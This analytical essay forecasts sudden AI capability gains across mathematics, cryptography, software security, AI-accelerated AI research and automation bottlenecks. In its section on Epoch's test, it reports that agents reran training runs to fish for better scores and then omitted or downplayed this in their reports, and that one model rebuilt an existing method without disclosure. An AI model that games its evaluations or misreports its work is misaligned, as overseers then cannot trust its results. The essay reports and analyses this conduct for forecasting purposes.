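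Each failure must do little harm, because an average of 99 come before the first success. If each does $1,000 of damage, they add an average of $99,000 to the cost of the success. This requirement rules out treating patients by trial and error, but not searching for proofs.

Finally, the tries must not all fail for the same reason. An agent might have a 10% chance per try on a tenth of problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but 500 tries at every problem will solve only a tenth of them. This matters less when solving any problem on a long list would be useful. One try at each of 4,000 problems gives 40 successes on average, whether or not the failures are related.

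### Mathematics

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 worked much like that last example. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the number of significant results at 706. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them, and the failures left mathematics no worse off.

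The checking was less complete. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Computer checks are meant to catch errors of this kind.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, could be checked much more reliably. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. It ran to 17 million lines, which Kai Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. As Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, people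 still have to check that the code states the intended theorem, but that statement is short. Alpöge describes working with Claude, so the proof is better evidence for the value of a reliable check than for the value of repeated attempts.

AI produced three mathematical results within six months. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Kai Williams calls the first somewhat famous problem to be resolved by a language model. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October, AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

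Few people expected the last step so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Yet the problem was an obvious one to watch. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that people had named it in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

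This is the clearest case of a sudden change in capability, although there is no unit of theorem difficulty for comparing it properly with the earlier trend. AI may also have brought the result forward by less than the forecasts suggest. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it holds, people would have had a proof at about the same time without AI.

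Little of this has reached ordinary life, and even mathematicians cannot yet do much with the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes a description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". The computer check settles whether the hypothesis is true, but people will take much longer to extract the ideas that mathematicians hoped to gain from a proof.

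### Cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, affects daily life more directly. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, after two years of expert review had missed it. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day. It was not yet in use, so the public was not harmed.

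On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of new standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. The main result was a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind those standards. A panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. It matters because it means that scaling up these standards would strengthen them much less than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve, but other findings in the same release support the security of a less efficient type of lattice system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* therefore greatly overstates the result when it says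 Anthropic has "broken lattice cryptography".

The public knows little about the discoveries that matter most for now. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results.

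Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which systems are affected, and outsiders disagree about how serious this is. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had a briefing, calls it serious, while a former National Security Agency (NSA) official thinks people are reading too much into the warnings. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some former officials see the government's moves more as preparation for an uncertain future than as a response to a current break.

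The response was faster than earlier plans. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the new standards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own moves from several years away to the first half of 2027. So far these are mostly plans, and the two companies can change their systems more easily than a hospital or a power grid can.

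Governments had foreseen the danger from quantum computers and had replacements ready. Luckily, the same replacements also deal with weaknesses found by AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, takes the episode as a sign that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody listed beforehand, and that any fixed list of what it will do therefore starts from a bad premise. That is fair, but after HAWK in July a forecaster could have put "cryptography" on the list, even though the details would still have been a surprise.

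The clearest effect on the public so far is financial. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, whose security depends on cryptography, fell by more than 10% to under $51,000 the day after the NSA's warning. Like the sell-off in software shares, this shows that investors' expectations changed suddenly. Nobody has reported a theft that used the new findings.

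### Software flaws and the November outages

There is better data on software security, where Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The public count of flaws has since risen sharply. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a recount that found 89,849 newly published flaws from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October 2026 alone had 17,049, about twice the monthly average for the previous nine months and nearly four times the figure for October 2025.

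That is a sudden change, and AI is the most likely cause. An analyst at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, although the records do not show who or what found each flaw. But the number of flaws marked for urgent repair has hardly grown. So the count is a much better measure of how fast people are finding weaknesses than of how much danger the public is in.

In mid-November, a series of failures made many people suspect that the danger had arrived. The table gives the causes that the organisations or officials named, as reported by Lichtenberg, Walker (2026) in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* and Kuo (2026) in *Patch Me If You Can*.

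| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365, for nearly 24 hours | A bug in a July update, with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| November 13 | US air traffic, for over four hours, with more than 9,100 flights cancelled that day | Contractor's maintenance on cables; a flood of network traffic destabilised old equipment |
| November 16 | Payments at Chase bank | An internal software bug |
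| November 16 | United Airlines departures, for about 90 minutes | A "technology issue" |
| November 17 | Apple's iCloud and other services | A faulty internal update |
| November 17 | A classified NSA network | Routine maintenance |

No company or agency attributed any of these failures to an attack. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that they were connected.

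A more plausible link to AI is that organisations are rushing to fix the flaws it finds and breaking things in the process. Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) reports that banks and the NSA gave this explanation for some outages, and the Council on Foreign Relations accepts it for many of them. The stated causes only partly support it. The cable work at the aviation agency had no obvious connection with AI, and Microsoft's faulty update was four months old. Overload explains the Microsoft and aviation failures at least as well. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that such cascading failures have happened for decades and have "nothing to do with shipping code with AI".

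It is not clear that November was unusual. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to November 16, the most in a year, but the preceding 30 days had three major outages, fewer than the typical five. These failures disrupted ordinary life, but there is little evidence that AI caused them. AI has probably contributed a lot to the rise in known flaws, which most people haven't noticed.

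Real attacks were happening as well. In the same week, hackers put code for stealing card details on the websites of 178 organisations, according to Kuo. Bosch (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* that US officials believe intruders used an AI-powered tool called ARTEX in recent breaches involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. These breaches are better evidence of harm from AI than the outages, although the attackers might have succeeded without the tool.

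### General gains or targeted training?

Most of the evidence suggests that these results did not come from training aimed at each field separately, which would have made them little help in predicting where AI will succeed next. OpenAI's model made progress on hundreds of different problems, mostly from a single prompt. Mythos Preview broke HAWK and also found flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic and OpenAI found their undisclosed weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which suggests that leading models in general had become capable enough to do so.

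But in all three fields, a program can often check the result, such as whether a proof is valid or an attack works. A company that trained a model on many checkable tasks could therefore see gains in all three without making it much better at anything else. Kai Williams raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but "struggle to plan a wedding". This is consistent with METR's findings that models are improving at tasks that need judgement but still often fall short. So the gains look general across checkable work, but these cases cannot show whether they extend further.

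### How far the sceptics' replies hold

Sceptics can reply that results in these fields are unusually easy to check, and this is a strong objection for most paid work. A couple cannot hold 500 weddings and keep the best one, and a lawyer cannot file 500 versions of a claim to see which wins. Such work still requires AI to succeed consistently, which comes more slowly.

More uses can join this group as their results become easier to check. The Riemann proof was checkable because AI helped to write millions of lines in a form that a computer could verify, which would have been impractical for people to do. Better tests and simulations could make parts of engineering checkable too, and experiments can check results in AI research. Some harmful uses, such as theft, need no special check because the thief can see whether the money has arrived.

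Another reply is that defenders have the same tools as attackers. So far, the evidence supports this fairly well. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that, by some measures, ransomware and other destructive attacks have fallen in recent months even as AI exposed more flaws. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before they release it, and each repair is permanent.

An attacker may need only one way in, though, while a defender who repairs each of 100 flaws with 99% reliability has a 37% chance of repairing them all. Not every flaw lets an attacker in, and good systems have several layers of protection, so the defender's real odds of keeping attackers out are better than 37%. But repairs also take time, and VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Large companies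 can probably keep up, but small firms and local governments often lack the staff, so the reply is much weaker for them.

The last reply is that institutions absorbed the shocks. HAWK failed during a review meant to find such failures, the companies reported their discoveries to the government, and the November outages ended within about a day. This is good evidence that a jump in capability need not cause a comparable increase in disruption.

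It is weaker evidence about the next shock. This time, the companies that made the discoveries chose to disclose them, and replacements for the weak cryptography already existed, but that might not happen again. Soghoian warns that switching to replacements without years of planning and testing could take important systems down. If the patching explanation for November is even partly right, something similar has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too. If a hostile group makes the next such discovery first, defenders may not learn of it until it has caused damage.

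## Estimating how far AI speeds up AI research

The estimates so far assume a fixed pace of improvement, usually one doubling of time horizons every 3.6 months. But AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If better models make the research faster, the doubling time will shrink, and a level of reliability that looks four years away could arrive in one or two.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses "AI R&D automation" to mean delegating research work to AI. It notes that "recursive self-improvement" often refers to the last stage of this automation, when nobody needs to intervene. The difference matters because research can speed up a great deal before that stage, while people are still running it.

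### When the loop speeds itself up

Better software lets a company get the same performance from less computing. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the work goes faster. But each doubling also uses up the easiest remaining improvements, so the next one takes more work. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the balance between these two effects as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input (all the research done so far).

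For efficiency to double once more, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. If AI supplies all the research labour, the work also goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

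| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 year 8 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years 2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so a forecaster can't tell from these estimates alone whether the loop will speed up. Some come from fields with long records, such as chess programs and image recognition, and may not carry over to language models. Davidson's later modelling used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes 0.6 times as long.

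An r below 1 wouldn't rule out sudden change either. Suppose r is 0.7 and automation makes research ten times as fast at the start. Research would then slow down, but it would return to its old pace only after efficiency had doubled nearly eight times, a 200-fold gain. Those doublings would take about as long as 2.6 doublings took before automation.

### Do experiments set a limit?

The formula counts labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and computing matter equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the AI labour then multiplies research input by only 1.41, and the loop accelerates only if r is above 2, which is higher than most of Davidson's range.

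One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments, both inputs double and r again only needs to be above 1. This reply works for small experiments, but it fails if the experiments that matter have to be nearly as large as the leading models, because companies train leading models on as many chips as they can get, however efficient the software is.

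*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how readily labour can replace computing in AI research. In the simpler version of their model, labour could readily replace computing, but in the version that allowed for the growing size of leading models, each input limited what the other could do. The second result limits how much extra labour can help. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and the two inputs counted equally, even unlimited labour would only double research input.

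The number of chips isn't fixed either. Better models earn AI companies more revenue, which they can spend on more chips, creating a second loop. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to make the chips and build the data centres.

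### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much research has sped up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a few METR staff, doing the work of two or three people, spent mid-August to late October 2026 at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use.

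METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025. The public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores are too low, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

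Mowshowitz accepts that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but argues that data from the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

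METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So far people have been running the loop with AI's help, so the formula for r, which assumes that AI supplies all the labour, does not yet apply.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and METR's estimates of progress in algorithms, saying the information could help other developers move faster. That explanation is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

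There are reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future because of its willingness to criticise redactions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic also had money at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

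Anthropic has publicly described a slightly smaller speedup than it estimated privately. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

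Google has reported less progress. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that, according to the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, the model has not reached Google's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. Companies define their thresholds differently, so this doesn't show that Google's research has sped up less, but Anthropic's figure may not hold for the whole industry. For a forecast, 1.4 to 1.9 is a reasonable range for the speedup in progress, and 1.9 is the better figure for Anthropic alone.

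### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the pace has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has four steps.

1. Progress comes from more computing for training and from better software. If computing grows as before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
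2. Improving software takes both labour and computing for experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour, so by now the speed-up may have to be about tenfold.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to this figure.

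The first step is reasonable. A factor of 2.5 to 3 implies that software accounted for between half and two thirds of earlier progress. But the result depends heavily on the initial estimate of acceleration. The table applies the first two steps to METR's range of estimates, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that software accounted for half of earlier progress. The last three columns show how much more research labour is needed for different weights of labour relative to computing.

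| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of software progress due to AI | Labour's weight ⅔ | Labour's weight ½ (Cotra) | Labour's weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15 |
| 2.9 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 16 | 66 |

With METR's main estimate, the speed-up is between about 4 and 15. With the figure for all developers, it is between 2 and 4.

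The second step also assumes that the supply of computing for experiments does not cap progress. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing were 0.5, unlimited labour would at most double software progress, so it could not produce the 2.4 in the third row. If METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, either labour can replace computing more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI has helped researchers learn more from each experiment. METR's assessment is some of the only evidence from inside a working laboratory that computing does not tightly limit progress. It would be stronger evidence if METR's reasons for crediting AI were public.

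We can check the third step with the formula for r. Under Cotra's assumptions, each doubling by which software runs ahead of its old trend multiplies the labour needed by 2^(2/r), which is 3.2 if r is 1.2. Going from a speed-up of 6 to one of 10 takes less than half a doubling. But if software efficiency used to double every year and AI had driven it at 2.4 times that pace for a full year, it would be 1.4 doublings ahead, and the speed-up would have to be about 30-fold. That seems too high, so either AI has been the main cause for only a few months or the model is wrong. In either case, the tenfold figure is inferred from several rough assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

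The agreement with staff reports in the fourth step is weak support. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was of little use for judging the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. As recently as March, the median answer at Anthropic was a fourfold gain in output. A threefold rise in eight months is possible, but part of the difference more likely comes from how the question was asked and who answered it.

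In July, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) had started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging 8 times as much code as before. If the new code is as good and as compact as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher gets done. In one version, coding has become at least 23 times as fast, researchers spend the time they save on other work, and the overall speed-up is 2.75. These figures may be too high, because the evidence from software engineering suggests that the new code is probably less valuable than the old. Kwa guessed that a speed-up of about 3.5 would be enough to double R&D progress, not counting growth in computing. This is close to the fourfold figure that Cotra's second step gives for a doubling.

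Cotra defines a tenfold speed-up as each researcher getting ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast. This definition makes the figure harder to believe. If a tenth of a researcher's former work got no faster, the speed-up could not exceed ten even if AI did the rest instantly. Researchers still choose the questions and judge the results, which surely took more than a tenth of their time. A speed-up of 3 to 6 times fits the evidence better.

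### What agents manage on their own

To supply the labour for the loop, AI has to do more than speed up people who already know what to look for. Epoch AI tested whether agents could discover something new (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

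GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown, and the improvement seems to have come from known methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost the same training run until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 itself wrote that it was trying "to fish for better checkpoints". In its final report it barely acknowledged having done so, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeats out of its report entirely.

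Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still could not match the original result. So the agents had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

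In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less defined task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

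The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey the team ran beforehand, nine of the eleven researchers who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but never rethought the approach.

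Those AI reviews may matter more for a forecast than the rejections. The agents' own reviewing software never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, companies can use its verdicts to train AI to do better research, and progress could be quick. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the software may reject everything.

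Both studies are small. Epoch tested one invention and the Princeton-led team tested two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written those papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the Princeton-led study, are also leading proponents of the case for gradual change, though the team published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check the work. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways.

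Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of AI development may consist of raising the score on an existing measure, which agents already do well. The newest models are also better than the ones tested, and METR found that models improved over the past year on tasks that call for judgement.

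OpenAI's agents are uneven even on ordinary research tasks. According to OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing complex code for inference, which means running a finished model. The gap is 2.4 log odds. At the pace of 2 log odds a year estimated earlier for OpenAI's agents, the weaker skill would reach the stronger one's current level in about 15 months. This assumes that both skills improve at the average rate, which is not certain, but such a gap may not hold research back for long.

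### Four claims that are easy to confuse

In September 2026, Narayanan argued that people treat four things as one: delegating research tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the research process, and faster progress. The results above give evidence on each.

AI researchers already routinely delegate work to agents. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest users reach about $23,000. This usage shows that researchers find agents useful, but not how often the agents' work succeeds.

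A company has automated a task only when an AI agent can finish it without help. OpenAI's agents are about halfway to that point on tasks that take a few hours. Epoch AI has proposed a more detailed measure, which lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A forecaster could track the share of tasks at each level, although the first ratings are Epoch's own judgements.

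To automate the whole research process, AI would also have to decide which tasks to do, notice when an approach has failed and recognize when a question has been answered. The agents in the Epoch and Princeton-led tests could not do this. Even a rating of 5 on every listed task might not show that AI can, because much of the difficulty is in choosing between tasks. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also expected overall progress to rise less than its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

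Faster progress is the only one of the four that matters directly for the forecast, and METR's assessment suggests that progress has already sped up, even though the research process hasn't been automated. Narayanan's distinctions are therefore a good reason not to infer progress from the number of tasks that researchers delegate, but they don't show that faster progress requires AI that can do research alone. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If people can keep doing the open-ended tasks themselves, research can go on speeding up for some time, though they will increasingly limit its pace.

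### Why mistakes matter less here, and where they still do

AI research is better suited to unreliable AI than most jobs are. Failed experiments don't harm customers, a company can run thousands of them at once, and one useful discovery can go into every later model. Researchers at AI companies also don't need a regulator's approval to try a new agent.

Repeating an experiment can also make up for an agent that is usually wrong. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to a training method and 1% of them help. A small test accepts all the good ones, along with 5% of the useless ones, which score well by luck. That leaves 10 good changes and about 50 useless ones. Testing those 60 again with fresh runs should leave the 10 good ones and only two or three useless ones. About four out of five of the remaining changes then work, even though the agent itself hasn't improved.

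The same example shows how an agent can spoil its own results. If it reruns a useless method 20 times and reports only the best score, the chance of passing that test rises from 5% to 64%. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did something like this in Epoch's test. A company can prevent it by running the final test itself, but then somebody has to design a test the agent can't exploit, which takes the kind of judgement agents lack.

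Reliability matters much more when a test is expensive. If an experiment costs $1,000 and one idea in 100 works, each success costs $100,000, which a leading AI company can easily afford. If each idea has to be tried in a training run that costs $10 million, each success costs $1 billion. Small experiments can filter out most bad ideas, but some changes that help a small model don't help a large one. An agent that wastes experiments will therefore run out of computing power sooner than a careful researcher would.

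Some mistakes also get past the tests. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. In a company's training software, flaws like these could slow later work or damage a model without anyone noticing. The AI Security Institute points out that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. An error in one model's training data could then reach its successors and be hard to trace.

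Unreliability is therefore a weak argument that AI research won't speed up, but a better one that people will stay involved. How quickly AI could replace them affects whether progress meets the first section's cut-off for a sudden change in capability, which is time horizons doubling every two months. That is 1.8 times as fast as METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. A second acceleration about as large as the one METR estimates at Anthropic would be enough, provided that it made time horizons grow faster by the same factor.

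If r is 1.2, AI supplies all the research labour and experiments set no limit, the loop alone would raise the pace 1.8-fold after about five doublings of software efficiency. That would take two years if the first doubling takes six months. AI would then have to take over the research by about the middle of 2028 to meet the cut-off by the end of 2030, a few months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The speed-up could come sooner if the takeover itself brings a large jump in speed, as in the earlier example with r at 0.7. If experiments do set a limit, it could take much longer or never happen.

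## Finding the steps that hold the rest back

Because of bottlenecks, automating most of a job can change little, and automating the last part can change a great deal.

### Why the last tenth is worth so much

Suppose AI makes a share s of a job instant and people spend all their time on the rest. Output per worker is then

1 / (1 − s)

times what it was. It doubles at 50%, rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, and has no fixed limit as s approaches 100%. Each halving of the remaining work doubles output, so going from 90% to 95% multiplies output by as much as going from nothing to 50%. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the original job every year, output would grow by 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth. AI would be improving at a constant pace, but the effect would look modest for years and then sudden.

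In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the case where AI does 90% of a job as one where "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that this depends on demand. Lawyers who no longer review documents may do more for each client, or clients may need fewer lawyers. The formula gives what a worker could produce, which may be more than customers want.

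It is also easy to overestimate s. In an interview quoted in Kling (2026), *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan describes chief executives who watch Claude take 20 minutes to build a prototype that would have taken two people two weeks. They don't see the "last 90%, or even the last 99%" of the work that turns it into a product. If the prototype is a tenth of the work, building it instantly raises output by only 11%. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist tells Mounk that radiologists spend about 30% of their time on scans. Even a perfect scan reader would therefore raise their output by at most 43%.

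### When each step affects the value of the others

The simple formula treats steps as separate blocks of time. In the model of Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, a mistake at any step also reduces the value of all the others. The name refers to a seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Expected output is

kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where each q is the share of the product's value that survives that step on average. The other terms are the amount of capital (k), how strongly output responds to it (a), the number of steps (n), and output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes (B). Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that two mediocre workers cannot replace a good one.

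Suppose nine steps each preserve 90% of a product's value and the tenth preserves 50%. The product keeps 19% of its full value, and perfecting the tenth step adds another 19 points. If the other nine steps are already perfect, the same improvement adds 50 points. The better AI gets at everything else, the more a company gains by fixing the step that lags. The product's value therefore rises steeply as the steps improve, but this growth doesn't last because quality cannot exceed 100%.

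Kremer also considers processes whose steps happen in sequence. A late mistake wastes more finished work, so the best workers should do the last steps. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands. By the same logic, companies would give unreliable AI the early steps and keep people for the final ones, much as software engineers have moved from writing code to reviewing it.

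Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others and can do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return on automating the next, and a company may adopt several tools at once even if each improves gradually. For example, suppose a product is worth $100, and two of the tasks in making it can each be automated with a $45 tool that multiplies the product's value by 1.4. One tool alone adds $40, less than its cost, but both add $96 and cost $90. If the tools improve gradually, the company goes from using neither to using both when the multiplier passes about 1.38.

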